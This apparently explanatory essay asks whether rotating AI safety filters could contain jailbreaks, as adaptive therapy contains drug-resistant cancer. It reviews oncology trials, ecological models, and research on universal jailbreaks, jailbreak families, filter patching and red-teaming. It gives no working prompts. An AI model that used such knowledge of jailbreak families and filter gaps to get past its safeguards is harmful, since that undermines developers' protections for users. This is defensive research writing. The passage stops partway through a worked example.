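# Can rotating safety filters hold back jailbreaks, as adaptive therapy holds back resistant cancer?

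## What is adaptive therapy, and what would its counterpart for jailbreaks be?

Adaptive therapy is a cancer treatment in which doctors pause or switch drugs according to how the tumour responds, to control the tumour rather than eradicate it. It rests on an idea from ecology. Drug-sensitive cells compete with resistant ones, so leaving some sensitive cells alive may hold back the resistant ones. The question here is whether the same idea could help defend AI models against jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to make a model give help that its safeguards should refuse.

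Defending a model against jailbreaks looks superficially like treating a cancer that keeps coming back. A developer patches one trick, attackers move to another, and the developer patches that one too. *Can Safety Fine-Tuning Be More Principled?* compares this to a cat-and-mouse game, in which each fix targets one attack mechanism and many similar ones may stay open. If patching familiar tricks mostly drives attackers towards tricks that nobody can yet stop, perhaps a defender should rotate filters, keeping some switched off at any time, so that the familiar tricks continue to crowd out the worse ones. This is an odd proposal because it means letting known attacks through on purpose. The equivalent approach in oncology makes sense because of particular facts about tumours.

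### Why the highest dose can backfire

Doctors usually give chemotherapy at the maximum tolerated dose, the most a patient's body can stand, to kill as many cancer cells as possible. Robert Gatenby, the cancer researcher behind adaptive therapy, acknowledges in *Does Curing Cancer Kill Patients*, an essay for Project Syndicate, that aggressive chemotherapy consistently cures Hodgkin's lymphoma and testicular cancer. According to *Eco-Evolutionary Thinking in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2026), treatment guidelines still endorse the maximum dose in many metastatic settings, where the cancer has spread through the body, and it has substantially lengthened survival there.

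It rarely cures the cancer in those settings. For any given drug, a tumour contains some sensitive cells, which the drug suppresses, and some resistant ones. According to *The 2019 mathematical oncology roadmap*, resistant cells are almost always there before the first dose.

An example with invented numbers shows why that matters. Suppose a tumour has room and nutrients for 1,000 cells (a real one has vastly more), and that 990 of them are sensitive and 10 resistant. The tumour is full, so neither type can grow much. A drug that kills 95% of the sensitive cells shrinks the tumour to about 60 cells, which looks like success on a scan. But the resistant cells' share has risen from one in a hundred to one in six, and there is now room for 940 more cells. As long as the drug continues, the resistant cells face little competition for that room. The tumour grows back, and the drug now has little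 effect on it.

Biologists call this competitive release. A resistant type grows because treatment has removed the sensitive type that was holding it back. The drug in the example helped the resistant cells by killing the sensitive cells that were competing with them, not by making the resistant cells divide faster. *Adaptive therapy and its challenges* (Wu, Strobl and Scott, 2026) gives competitive release as the reason treatment aimed at eradication may speed up the spread of resistance in advanced cancers.

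### Control in place of eradication

Gatenby and colleagues coined the term "adaptive therapy" in *Adaptive Therapy* (2009). They noted that when an untreated tumour contains resistant cells, it usually contains few. Their explanation was that resistance puts a cell at a disadvantage when the drug is absent. For example, a cell that uses energy to break down a drug has less left for dividing. As some support, the paper reports that resistant cells in culture typically lose their resistance when researchers take the drug away, and that lung cancer cells resistant to the drug gemcitabine multiply and move less than sensitive ones.

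So in an untreated tumour the sensitive cells outcompete the resistant ones, and killing all the sensitive cells ends that competition. Gatenby and colleagues proposed replacing "treatment-for-cure" with "treatment-for-stability". The doctor would keep adjusting the dose to hold the tumour at a fixed size, so that a large population of sensitive cells survived and suppressed the resistant ones. In their simulations, patients treated this way lived much longer than those given high doses, and experiments on mice with human ovarian tumours suggested that the approach was feasible.

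The idea came from farming. Gatenby's essay describes the diamondback moth, a crop pest first recorded in Illinois in 1854 that spread throughout North America within five decades. Chemicals never got rid of it for long, and by the late 1980s biologists had found strains that resisted every known insecticide. Most farmers now spray only when the infestation passes a threshold. *Resistance Management for Cancer* (Seyedi, Harris and colleagues, 2024) traces this approach, called integrated pest management, to a 1959 paper by Stern and colleagues. The approach's rules include using the lowest dose that works and leaving some refuges unsprayed, so that insects still sensitive to the pesticide survive. Pest managers also try never to use two pesticides with the same mode of action in a row. That practice is the closest parallel in this history to rotating filters, closer than the best-known form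 of adaptive therapy, which switches a single drug on and off.

*A survey of open questions in adaptive therapy* (West, Adler and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes two versions of the treatment. In dose skipping, the doctor gives a high dose until the tumour has shrunk by a set amount, then gives none until it has grown back to an upper threshold, and then starts again. The period without the drug is called a treatment holiday. The first clinical trial, in prostate cancer, used a form of dose skipping in which treatment stopped when a blood marker had fallen by half and restarted when the marker returned to its old level. In dose modulation, the doctor raises or lowers the dose at regular intervals depending on the tumour's response, and never has to stop the drug completely. Both differ from intermittent therapy, where the holidays come at fixed times regardless of how the tumour responds.

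Under dose skipping, the doctor stops treating the invented tumour when it has halved, which leaves 490 sensitive cells and 10 resistant ones (ignoring any growth of the resistant cells in the meantime). If both types then grow at the same rate, the tumour returns to 1,000 cells with 980 sensitive and 20 resistant. The resistant cells have doubled, but they are still only 2% of the tumour. If resistance slows growth, there will be fewer than 20. Whether a cycle can bring the mixture back to 990 and 10 depends on how fast each type grows and dies, both on and off the drug.

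### Jailbreaks, filters and patches

Developers train AI models to refuse some requests, such as requests for help with malware or weapons. A jailbreak uses a gap in that training to get a model to comply anyway. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) divides a jailbreak into an exploit (the wording that gets around the refusal) and a payload (the harmful request). It calls an exploit universal if it works with any payload. Anyone can copy a universal exploit and add their own request.

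A jailbreak that works can become more common because people copy it, much as a cell becomes more common by dividing. In 2023, a public website let people post universal jailbreaks, which other users voted up if they worked and down if they did not. The page listed the most popular ones near the top. Piet and colleagues describe a process in which a few people discover a jailbreak that works and many more then adopt it.

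Jailbreaks that share one technique, such as role-play or encoding the request, form a family. Grouping them is useful because one patch tends to stop most of a family. A patch is a change that developers make to a filter or a model to stop a family they have observed. A filter is a classifier or rule, separate from the model, that blocks suspect inputs or outputs.

In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) tested whether seeing one jailbreak is enough to block others like it. For each of six attack strategies, they assumed the defender had seen only one successful example. A language model then wrote about a thousand imitations per strategy, and the researchers retrained a filter on them. The attack success rate, the fraction of attempts that obtain the forbidden help, fell by 99.6% on average for attacks of the same kind. It fell by 93.6% for altered versions, which stood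 in for attackers adapting to the new defence. Refusals of harmless requests barely rose.

A developer can also patch the model itself. *PatchBench* (2026) collects confirmed failures of particular models, so that researchers can repair a model's internal workings and see what else the repair damages. Filters suit rotation better, partly because a developer can switch one off. Piet and colleagues also point out that retraining a leading model is slow and expensive, so its safety training is often months behind the latest jailbreaks, while a developer can update a separate classifier far more often.

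Developers find out what needs patching by monitoring their users' traffic and by red-teaming, which means having people or programs attack the system on the developer's behalf. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025) describes how this might work. A red team tries to get the model to fulfil a prepared set of harmful requests. Meanwhile, the developer patches every 24 hours, as it would with real users, or sooner if a red-teamer has already got more answers than a real attacker could use in a day.

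Patching has to continue because the attacks change. Piet and colleagues trained a detector on the first month of their data, from early 2023, and did not update it. Over nine months, the share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5%. This is good evidence that new jailbreaks replace old ones, but the attackers could not have been reacting to this detector, because the researchers ran it afterwards on records of old attacks.

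Developers have so far responded to jailbreaks mainly by adding layers of defence. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this strategy defence-in-depth, and Help Net Security's *Attackers keep finding new ways to fool AI* lists the typical layers: training the model to refuse, filtering inputs and outputs, and tracking what happens after release. For filters alone, the strategy means stacking, or running all available filters at once and adding new ones without removing old ones. Under rotation, developers would no longer run every filter at once.

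### From tumour cells to attackers

Other researchers have already treated attackers as an evolving population. *Co-evolutionary Dynamics of Attack and Defence in Cybersecurity* (2025) models attackers and defenders as two populations in which more successful strategies spread. *Hardening Agentic Web Populations Through Multi-Criterion Competitive Co-Evolution* (2026) takes a similar approach to jailbreaks and guardrails, and penalises the defender for refusing harmless requests.

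The parts of adaptive therapy would carry over to jailbreaks like this:

| In a tumour | In attacks on an AI model |
|---|---|
| Drug | Filter |
| Sensitive cell type | Jailbreak family that the filter blocks |
| Resistant cell type | Jailbreak family that the filter does not block |
| Cell growth | Adoption of a family by more attackers |
| Carrying capacity (the most cells that the tumour can support) | Total number of attempts that attackers make |
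| Competitive release | Spread of an unblocked family after a filter stops the popular one |
| Cost of resistance | Disadvantage of a filter-evading family while the filter is off |
| Treatment holiday | Period with the filter switched off |
| Tumour burden | Harm done by successful jailbreaks |
| Toxic side effects | Refusals of harmless requests |
| Blood marker or biopsy | Red-team results and samples of traffic |

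"Sensitive" and "resistant" always refer to a particular filter. A family that hides requests in code may be sensitive to a filter that decodes its inputs and resistant to one that looks for role-play. The worry is a family that resists every filter the defender has. Dose also has a rough counterpart, which is not in the table. A classifier scores each input and blocks those above a threshold, and lowering the threshold is a bit like raising the dose.

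Suppose attackers use three families of jailbreaks, and the defender has one filter for role-play, one for coded requests and none for the third family. With both filters on, only jailbreaks from the third family still work, so attackers will find and share those. If the defender runs only one filter at a time, either role-play or coded requests will always work, and in theory fewer attackers will bother with the third family. The defender tracks how common each family is and switches filters before any of them becomes too common.

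### The four conditions

West and colleagues list three conditions that the success of adaptive therapy in tumours is thought to depend on: resistance lowers a cell's fitness, sensitive cells can suppress resistant ones by competition, and the treatment reduces the number of sensitive cells. A working filter meets the third more or less by definition. The first two remain real conditions for jailbreaks, and the practice of adaptive therapy adds two more.

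1. **Jailbreak families compete.** Tumour cells need the same space and nutrients, so more of one type means less of another. For jailbreaks the scarce thing would have to be attackers' time or attention. An attacker who already has a working jailbreak must be less likely to look for another one, or to share it. If attackers simply collect everything that works, leaving a familiar family open holds nothing back.

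2. **Evading a filter costs a jailbreak something.** The cost has to show when the filter is off, or the evasive family will not lose ground during the holiday. It might take the form of a longer prompt, more failed attempts or a worse answer from the model. West and colleagues note that in theory adaptive therapy can beat higher doses even without a cost of resistance, though a cost usually makes the gain larger. But slowing the rise of a resistant type is easier than reversing it. In the invented tumour, equal growth rates left the resistant share at 2% after the holiday, exactly where it stood when the holiday began.

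3. **Some successful jailbreaks are acceptable.** A patient on adaptive therapy lives with a larger tumour than the drugs could achieve for a while, and West and colleagues found this trade-off between delaying resistance and carrying more cancer in almost every version of their models. A defender who switches a filter off likewise accepts harm that the filter would have prevented. How much harm depends on the payload: an insulting joke is one thing and working instructions for a weapon are another.

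4. **The defender can measure the mix.** Wu and colleagues stress that doctors ideally need to know how much of a tumour is resistant as well as how big it is, and they put their hopes in tests for tumour DNA in the blood. The defender's version of this is an estimate of how common each family is among real attackers, including families that no filter detects. It would have to come from red-team results and samples of traffic, and it would have to arrive early enough for the defender to switch filters before an unblocked family has spread.

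## Has adaptive therapy delayed resistance in animals and patients?

Adaptive therapy has probably delayed resistance in mice, and it may have done so in one small trial of men with prostate cancer. No randomised trial has yet shown that it delays resistance in patients.

### The abiraterone pilot

The prostate trial took place at the Moffitt Cancer Center in Tampa, Florida. The men had metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer, which means the cancer had spread and kept growing even though earlier treatment had cut their testosterone to very low levels. The drug, abiraterone, blocks an enzyme that some tumour cells use to make their own testosterone. Doctors normally give it every day until it stops working.

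*Evolution-based mathematical models significantly prolong response to abiraterone* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2022) reports the full results. The researchers used a model of competing cell types to choose a dose-skipping rule based on PSA, a blood protein that roughly tracks the amount of prostate cancer. Each man stopped abiraterone when his PSA fell below half its pretreatment level and restarted when it climbed back. The researchers compared 17 men who followed this rule with 16 men from the same hospital who took the drug continuously.

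The median time before the cancer progressed on scans was 33.5 months under the adaptive rule and 14.3 months on continuous treatment. Median survival was 58.5 months against 31.3. By the time of the report, all 16 men in the comparison group had died. Seven of the 17 were alive, and four of those were still cycling on and off abiraterone after 53 to 70 months. On average, the men on adaptive therapy spent 46% of their time in the trial off the drug. (The paper's discussion section puts this at 54%, which looks like a slip, because 54% was their average dose relative to continuous treatment.)

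These are very large differences to get from giving patients less of a drug, so it matters a lot whether the two groups were alike to begin with.

### The dispute over the comparison

The argument about this began with an earlier report on the same trial, *Integrating evolutionary dynamics into treatment of metastatic castrate-resistant prostate cancer* (Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues, 2017). It covered only the first 11 patients and concluded that they had done better than both the 16 men at Moffitt and 546 men in an older phase III trial of abiraterone.

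Mistry (2021), in *On the reporting and analysis of a cancer evolutionary adaptive dosing trial*, objected to both comparisons. The phase III trial had enrolled men before their first dose, so it included some who would never respond to abiraterone, whereas Moffitt had admitted only men whose PSA had already halved. The report gave no information about the health of the 16 men. Several blood measurements, including lactate dehydrogenase and haemoglobin, help to predict how long abiraterone will work, and the adaptive group could have started with better values. Mistry concluded that patients should stay on continuous dosing until someone had run a proper randomised trial.

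In *Response to Mistry* (2021), Zhang, Cunningham and colleagues on the Moffitt team largely conceded the point about design. They called both groups "imperfect controls" and said that a pilot was never meant to have a randomised arm. They also supplied some of the missing data, which showed that the two Moffitt groups had similar PSA levels before treatment, Gleason scores (a grading of how abnormal the cancer looks under a microscope) and sites of spread. But the hospital had not routinely measured lactate dehydrogenase in the comparison group, so nobody can check whether the groups matched on it. The team had planned to follow up with a randomised trial, but by then doctors had begun to give abiraterone at an earlier stage of the disease.

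The 2022 report addresses some of these problems by adding six patients, several years of follow-up and survival figures. The main weakness remains that men were not randomly assigned to the comparison group. Men who volunteer for an experimental schedule with frequent clinic visits may be fitter, or more attentive to their health, than those who do not. It is also not entirely clear how the 16 men in the comparison group came to be on continuous treatment. The 2017 report says they either declined to join the trial or were treated before it opened, but the later papers say they all chose standard dosing.

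The trial's definition of progression also gave the adaptive group an advantage on time to progression, a problem Mistry did not raise. If a scan showed the cancer growing while a man was on a treatment holiday, he went back on abiraterone and stayed in the trial. Only growth during treatment counted as progression. This is a reasonable way to measure how long the drug keeps working, but men on continuous treatment had no holidays, so any growth on their scans counted. The definition cannot explain the difference in survival, so survival is the more convincing result.

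Even if adaptive therapy did help these men, the trial gives only indirect evidence of why. The researchers inferred the number of resistant cells by fitting the model to each man's PSA readings, rather than counting them, and assumed that sensitive and resistant cells produce about the same amount of PSA. They estimated that sensitive cells grew by 1.56% a day and resistant ones by 0.91%, which fits the idea that resistance slows growth. But the first figure came from men's PSA before treatment and the second from men whose cancer had already progressed on the drug, so the stage of the disease might explain part of the difference.

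The team also used the model to study why most of the 17 men eventually progressed, and the simulations suggested overtreatment. The protocol required a scan to confirm each response, and scans happened only every three months, so some men stayed on abiraterone until their PSA was below a tenth of its starting level. In the simulations, stopping late removed too many sensitive cells and let the resistant ones take over, while restarting late did little harm. This explanation is plausible, but it comes from the same data the researchers used to fit the model.

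### Why earlier on-off trials showed no advantage

Randomised trials much larger than the Moffitt pilot had already tested pausing hormone treatment for prostate cancer, and pausing had not prolonged survival. *A Phase 1b Adaptive Androgen Deprivation Therapy Trial* (Zhang, Gallaher and colleagues, 2022) describes the largest of these, SWOG 9346. The men in it had cancer that still responded to testosterone-lowering drugs. They all took the drugs for seven months, called the induction phase, and those whose PSA fell below 4 nanograms per millilitre then received either continuous or intermittent treatment. Median survival was seven months longer on continuous treatment, but the trial was statistically inconclusive about whether intermittent treatment was as good.

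The Moffitt researchers blame the induction phase, arguing that seven months of full treatment killed nearly all of the sensitive cells and left too few to hold back the resistant ones when the treatment holidays began. In the invented tumour, this would be like treating until only 60 cells were left, instead of stopping at 500. When the team simulated the SWOG schedule, intermittent and continuous treatment gave the same results. They make a similar criticism of a trial that used fixed eight-month intervals, which in their simulations were long enough for resistant cells to become dominant.

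If they are right, SWOG 9346 was never a test of adaptive therapy. But they proposed this explanation after the result was known, and their own next trial fits it rather badly. In that trial, 16 men with the same stage of disease as the SWOG patients had a much shorter induction phase, with at most 12 weeks of combined treatment, so that more sensitive cells would survive. Their median PSA after induction was 0.09, far below the SWOG cut-off of 4. If a PSA below 4 shows that the sensitive cells are almost gone, these men should have had hardly any left either. Yet only two of the 16 had progressed on scans after a median follow-up of 26 months, and the two who seemed to benefit most had a complete response on scans after induction.

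The researchers acknowledge that PSA depends on testosterone as well as on the number of cancer cells, so it can fall by more than the tumour shrinks. That would resolve the problem with the second trial, but it would also weaken the evidence that induction had wiped out the sensitive cells in SWOG 9346. The second trial also had no comparison group, so it cannot show that a shorter induction phase works better.

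### Carboplatin in mice

Animal experiments can test the mechanism more directly, because researchers can choose how many resistant cells a tumour starts with. In *Adaptive Therapy Exploits Fitness Deficits in Chemotherapy-Resistant Ovarian Cancer*, Hockings, Lakatos and colleagues (2025) grew human ovarian tumours in mice. Some tumours started with only cells sensitive to the chemotherapy drug carboplatin, some with only resistant cells, and some with 80% sensitive and 20% resistant cells. Mice on standard treatment got three large doses four days apart, while those on adaptive therapy got one large dose and then weekly doses that depended on how their tumours were changing.

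Adaptive therapy did best against the sensitive tumours. Four of the five mice survived to the end of the experiment, 20 weeks after treatment began, without their tumours growing. The researchers had to kill the fifth because it was losing weight, but found no tumour in it. Median survival on standard treatment was 18.75 weeks from the injection of the tumour cells.

The mixed tumours are a better test of whether sensitive cells can hold back resistant ones. In mice with these tumours, median survival was 11.25 weeks on standard treatment, while too few mice died on adaptive therapy to calculate a median. Two of the adaptively treated mice died early with large tumours, and resistant cells had taken over one of those tumours. The difference between the treatments was just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.06), which is unsurprising because each standard-treatment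 group had only two mice.

Against the fully resistant tumours, adaptive therapy failed in every mouse, though it did better than the standard doses. Mice given standard doses lived for a median of 5.75 weeks, compared with 15.25 weeks for mice given no drug. The researchers suggest that the drug may have caused competitive release by killing the few cells that were still sensitive. With two mice in each group, the difference could also be due to chance.

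A more serious problem is that the adaptively treated mice received more carboplatin in total. They lived longer and kept getting small doses, whereas the standard group got nothing after the third injection. Hockings and colleagues accept that their experiment cannot separate the effect of the schedule from that of the extra drug. However, the average daily dose was no higher under adaptive therapy, and they cite an earlier experiment in which repeated standard treatment still did worse.

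The study adds to the Moffitt trial by directly measuring the disadvantage of resistance when no drug is present. The researchers grew sensitive and resistant cells together without the drug and counted them over time. In ordinary, nutrient-rich culture fluid, the resistant cells increased their share. When the researchers cut the nutrient serum to a twentieth of the usual level, the sensitive cells grew faster than the resistant ones by 0.08 doublings a day. At that rate, the ratio of sensitive to resistant cells doubles about every 12 days. The resistant cells also died more often when they had sensitive neighbours. Resistant cells seemed to be at a disadvantage in untreated mice too, where their share after 12 weeks was below its starting level in every mixed tumour.

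Sensitive cells suppressed resistant ones in three of the four pairs tested. In the fourth, the two types grew about equally well, and competition did more harm to whichever was rarer. Resistance can therefore be a disadvantage only under some conditions, which for these cells meant when food was scarce. Testing each jailbreak in isolation could similarly miss a disadvantage that comes with evading a filter.

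### The randomised trials

Two randomised trials should give a better answer for patients. Neither has published results yet.

ANZadapt is the closer of the two to the Moffitt pilot. According to the Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy in metastatic prostate cancer*, it is designed for 168 men in Australia and the Netherlands with the same stage of disease. Each man takes either abiraterone or a similar drug, enzalutamide, and is randomly assigned to take it continuously or follow the Moffitt stopping rule. The trial began in November 2022. The *ANZadapt* page of ANZUP, the Australian and New Zealand group that co-sponsors the trial, now lists it as "In Follow-up".

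Randomisation should deal with most of Mistry's objections, but not with the problem of how to count progression. The main outcome is the time until treatment fails. Clinical Trials Finder's *Phase II Randomised Controlled Trial of Patient-specific Adaptive vs. Continuous Abiraterone* defines failure as death, or at least two of three signs of progression while the patient is on treatment. Growth during a treatment holiday again does not count by itself. Overall survival, a secondary outcome, will be easier to interpret.

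The other trial, ACTOv, follows on from the ovarian mouse study. It is for women whose cancer has returned at least six months after the first day of their last cycle of platinum chemotherapy (Mukherjee and Lockley, 2024, *Study protocol for Adaptive ChemoTherapy for Ovarian cancer (ACTOv)*). It aims to compare standard carboplatin with doses adjusted to levels of CA125, a blood marker for ovarian cancer, in 80 women. Cancer Research UK's *A trial looking at adaptive therapy with carboplatin chemotherapy* gives 30 November 2026 as the planned end of recruitment, so results may be some way off.

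CA125, like PSA, tracks the whole tumour. In the Anticancer Fund's *Adaptive therapy shows promise in fighting drug-resistant cancer*, Michelle Lockley, who leads ACTOv, said that doses based on the resistant part would probably work better. Her team has begun to estimate that part from tumour DNA in the blood, but in only five patients so far. ACTOv does not use these estimates to set doses.

### One drug or several

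Even clear success in both trials would support only part of the case for rotating filters, because ANZadapt switches a single drug on and off in each man and ACTOv varies the dose of a single drug. The men in the Moffitt pilot also stayed on their older testosterone-lowering treatment during breaks from abiraterone. The nearest equivalent for an AI developer would be to leave the model's safety training in place and switch one filter on and off.

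When a doctor stops a single drug, all the cells it was suppressing can recover. But if the doctor starts a second drug at the same time, it may kill the cells that the pause was meant to save. Whether rotating drugs helps therefore depends on which cells each drug kills, and on whether enough competitors survive to hold back any cells that resist both. The second Moffitt trial let doctors choose between two kinds of hormone drug based on each man's testosterone level. But both kinds act on testosterone or the cell's response to it, and the trial did not compare choosing between them with using one kind alone.

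The closest evidence on rotation comes from mice. *Testing Adaptive Therapy Protocols Using Gemcitabine and Capecitabine* reports that adaptive therapy controlled human breast tumours in mice, and suggests that switching between the two drugs could improve it. Not all results in mice are encouraging. A 2026 study, *Density dependence and evolvability limit adaptive therapy in non-small cell lung cancer*, suggests that the therapy is limited by how much crowding slows the cells' growth and how readily they evolve. If crowding barely slows resistant cells, keeping sensitive ones alive does little to restrain them.

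## How can a series of treatments bring a mixed population back to its start?

A doctor could repeat a series of treatments indefinitely only if it restored both the tumour's size and its mix of sensitive and resistant cells. If both types grow at the same rate, dose skipping does not restore the mix in the invented tumour of 990 sensitive and 10 resistant cells, and the resistant cells are the majority after six cycles.

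A second drug can solve this problem under some conditions. *On the design and stability of cancer adaptive therapy cycles* (Vilela, Fassoni and Neves, 2024) proves that a treatment holiday followed by one drug and then another can return a tumour exactly to its starting state. This result is about as close as cancer research comes to a theory of rotating filters.

### Two types competing for room

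The simpler of their two models uses the competitive Lotka–Volterra equations, which ecologists apply to two species sharing a habitat. For a tumour with two types of cell, they are:

x₁′ = r₁x₁ [1 − (x₁ + a₁₂x₂)/k₁]

x₂′ = r₂x₂ [1 − (a₂₁x₁ + x₂)/k₂]

Here x₁ is the number of sensitive cells, x₂ is the number of resistant cells, and the dash marks a rate of change. The other letters have these meanings:

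- r₁ and r₂ are the rates at which each type grows when it has plenty of room.
- k₁ and k₂ are the carrying capacities, the most cells of each type that the tumour could support if the other type were absent.
- a₁₂ is how strongly a resistant cell crowds the sensitive cells, and a₂₁ is how strongly a sensitive cell crowds the resistant ones. A cell crowds its own type with a strength of 1, so a₂₁ = 1.2 means that a sensitive cell takes 20% more room from the resistant cells than another resistant cell would.

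The expression in square brackets is the fraction of room still free for that type. It is close to 1 in a nearly empty tumour and 0 in a full one. If it is negative, the type's numbers fall.

To find out which type wins in the long run, imagine a tumour full of sensitive cells, so that x₁ = k₁, and add a few resistant ones. They can grow only if a₂₁k₁ is less than k₂. In the same way, a few sensitive cells can grow in a tumour full of resistant ones only if a₁₂k₂ is less than k₁. That gives four possible outcomes:

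- If each type can grow when it is rare, the two coexist and settle at a fixed mixture.
- If only the sensitive cells can, they take over.
- If only the resistant cells can, they take over.
- If neither can, the winner depends on the starting mixture.

Suppose both carrying capacities are 1,000, a₁₂ is 0.5 and a₂₁ is 1.2. Resistant cells cannot invade a sensitive tumour, because 1.2 × 1,000 is more than 1,000, but sensitive cells can invade a resistant one, so the sensitive cells win. If a drug cuts the sensitive cells' carrying capacity to 400 and changes nothing else, resistant cells can invade, because 1.2 × 400 is 480, which is less than 1,000. Sensitive cells no longer can, because 0.5 × 1,000 is more than 400. The drug has reversed the outcome without acting on the resistant cells, which is another example of competitive release.

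Vilela and colleagues model a drug as a change in carrying capacities and crowding. Other researchers have the drug act on growth, or treat each dose as a sudden cut in cell numbers. *Persistence of n-Species Lotka–Volterra Models with Periodic Pulses* (Courcelle, MacDonald and Patel, 2026) uses sudden cuts and shows that it matters how resistance puts cells at a disadvantage. It compares two tumours in which sensitive cells would outcompete resistant ones without treatment. In one, resistant cells grow as fast as sensitive ones but are slowed more by crowding. In the other, resistant cells grow half as fast, which in this version of the equations also halves their carrying capacity.

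Under the survival conditions, the same treatment can favour different cells in the two tumours. One example is a dose that kills 60% of the sensitive cells and 36% of the resistant ones and is repeated every two units of time. The resistant cells take over the tumour in which their only handicap is crowding, but the sensitive cells prevail in the tumour in which resistance slows growth. Knowing that resistance handicaps cells is therefore not enough to choose a schedule.

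### Making the paths cross

In the two-type model of Vilela and colleagues, drug 1 works only on sensitive cells, while drug 2 works on both sensitive and resistant cells. The tumour is a point on a graph, with the number of sensitive cells on the horizontal axis and the number of resistant cells on the vertical axis. Each treatment moves the point along a path, and the aim is to join three paths into a loop.

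1. The doctor starts with a tumour small enough for both types to grow without drugs, but large enough for both to shrink under drug 2.
2. During a holiday of some chosen length, both types grow, so the point moves up and to the right.
3. Under drug 1 the sensitive cells decline while the resistant ones keep growing, so the point moves up and to the left. If the doctor continued for long enough, it would pass directly above the start, with the original number of sensitive cells but too many resistant ones.
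4. At some moment before that, the doctor switches to drug 2. Both types now shrink, and the point moves down and to the left.

The hard part is timing the switch so that drug 2 brings the point back exactly to the start. Vilela and colleagues find the right moment by tracing drug 2's effect backwards in time from the start. The resulting path contains every tumour that drug 2 would shrink to the starting size and mixture. Both types increase without limit going backwards, so the path continues up and to the right indefinitely.

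The holiday path, the drug 1 path and a vertical line up from the start enclose a region of the graph. If the backward path enters that region at the start, it must leave through the holiday path or the drug 1 path. It can't return to the vertical line, because the number of sensitive cells only increases along the backward path. If it crosses the drug 1 path, the crossing is the moment to switch drugs. If it crosses the holiday path, a holiday and drug 2 would return the population to its start without drug 1, and a shorter holiday brings drug 1 back into the cycle.

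Everything therefore depends on the backward path entering the region, which it does if it leaves the start more steeply than the holiday path. Vilela and colleagues show that this amounts to a cost of resistance:

(resistant growth in the holiday) ÷ (resistant decline under drug 2) < (sensitive growth in the holiday) ÷ (sensitive decline under drug 2)

In other words, cells resistant to drug 1 must take longer than sensitive ones to recover from a day of drug 2. This can happen if resistance slows their growth or makes them more vulnerable to drug 2.

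Some invented rates make this easier to follow. Suppose the rates stay constant, ignoring crowding, and compound continuously:

| Daily change | Sensitive | Resistant |
|---|---|---|
| Holiday | +4% | +2% |
| Drug 1 | −5% | +2% |
| Drug 2 | −8% | −8% |

A sensitive population takes two days of treatment holiday to recover from a day of drug 2, and a resistant population takes four. A cycle of 28 days' holiday, 8 days of drug 1 and 9 days of drug 2 then returns both types to their starting numbers. Adding up the daily percentage rates, the sensitive cells' growth of 28 × 4 equals their losses of 8 × 5 + 9 × 8, and the resistant cells' growth of 28 × 2 + 8 × 2 equals their losses of 9 × 8. If the resistant cells also grew by 4% a day in the holiday, a cycle could restore both types only by leaving out drug 1. Any time on drug 1 would leave a surplus of resistant cells, which the rest of the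 cycle couldn't remove without also removing too many sensitive ones.

The first existence theorem gives the general result. If the drugs act as described, the start is suitable and resistance has this disadvantage, then for every holiday shorter than some maximum length, exactly one duration of drug 1 and one duration of drug 2 bring both cell numbers back to the start. There are infinitely many such cycles, so a doctor could choose among them, for example to limit side effects.

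Competition matters less in this cycle than the idea behind adaptive therapy suggests. Resistant cells increase in number during the holiday and under drug 1. Sensitive cells sometimes grow faster, but only drug 2 reduces the number of resistant cells. For a defender with two filters, the equivalent would be a rotation in which each jailbreak family is blocked by at least one filter.

Vilela and colleagues raise an obvious objection themselves, that if drug 2 works on both types, the doctor could simply use it all the time. They answer that continuous use might release a third type that resists drug 2. Their other model includes this third type.

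### Three types and two drugs

The three-type model follows *Are Adaptive Chemotherapy Schedules Robust?* (Dua, Ma and Newton, 2021). S cells are sensitive to both drugs, R1 cells resist only drug 1, and R2 cells resist only drug 2. The variables x₁, x₂ and x₃ now stand for the shares of S, R1 and R2 in the tumour instead of their numbers, so they always add up to 1.

The shares change according to the adjusted replicator equations:

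xᵢ′ = xᵢ(fᵢ − F)/F, for i = 1, 2, 3

Here fᵢ is the fitness of type i and F is the tumour's average fitness, x₁f₁ + x₂f₂ + x₃f₃. A type's share grows when the type is fitter than average and shrinks when it is less fit. The standard replicator equations don't divide by F. Dividing by F changes how fast the shares move but not the path they follow, and it makes the equations match a random model of a finite tumour.

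Fitness comes from a table of pay-offs, called A, which gives the benefit that a cell of one type gets from meeting a cell of another. If cells meet at random, a type's average pay-off, (Ax)ᵢ, depends on the current shares. Dua and colleagues then set

fᵢ = 1 − wᵢ + wᵢ(Ax)ᵢ

so that wᵢ controls how much the pay-offs count. When wᵢ is 0, the type's fitness is 1 whatever the pay-offs are. The drugs act on these weights:

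w₁ = w₀(1 − C₁ − C₂)

w₂ = w₀(1 − C₂)

w₃ = w₀(1 − C₁)

C₁ and C₂ are the doses of the two drugs, each between 0 and 1, and the equations assume that the drugs' effects add up. Without drugs, all three weights equal w₀. A full dose of drug 1 sets the weights of S and R2 to zero, which reduces their fitness to 1 and leaves R1 as the only type with an advantage. A full dose of drug 2 does the same to S and R1, and favours R2. In this model, the types a drug hits lose share because another type is now fitter, not because the drug kills them directly.

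Vilela and colleagues proved a second existence theorem for this model. It requires that all the pay-offs give cells some advantage over the baseline fitness of 1, and that treatment start from a mixture in which, without drugs, S is fitter than R1 and R1 is at least as fit as R2. This ordering is how the model represents the fitness that cells lose by being resistant. For any drug holiday that ends before the ordering changes, exactly one duration of drug 1 and one of drug 2 return all three cell types to their starting shares.

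The loop is easier to close here than in the two-type model because drug 2 gives S and R1 the same fitness. Their shares fall in proportion under drug 2, so the ratio of S to R1 stays fixed. The holiday raises that ratio, because S is the fitter of the two, and drug 1 lowers it. A doctor who knew the shares could therefore give drug 1 after the holiday until the ratio returns to its starting value, then give drug 2 until R2 returns to its starting share. All three shares would then be back where they began.

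### A cycle worked through

Dua and colleagues use the following pay-offs:

| Pay-off to | From meeting S | From meeting R1 | From meeting R2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| R1 | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.3 |
| R2 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.2 |

S has the highest pay-off in every column, so without drugs it is always the fittest type and eventually fills the tumour. The model uses w₀ = 0.1 and starts with 80% S, 10% R1 and 10% R2.

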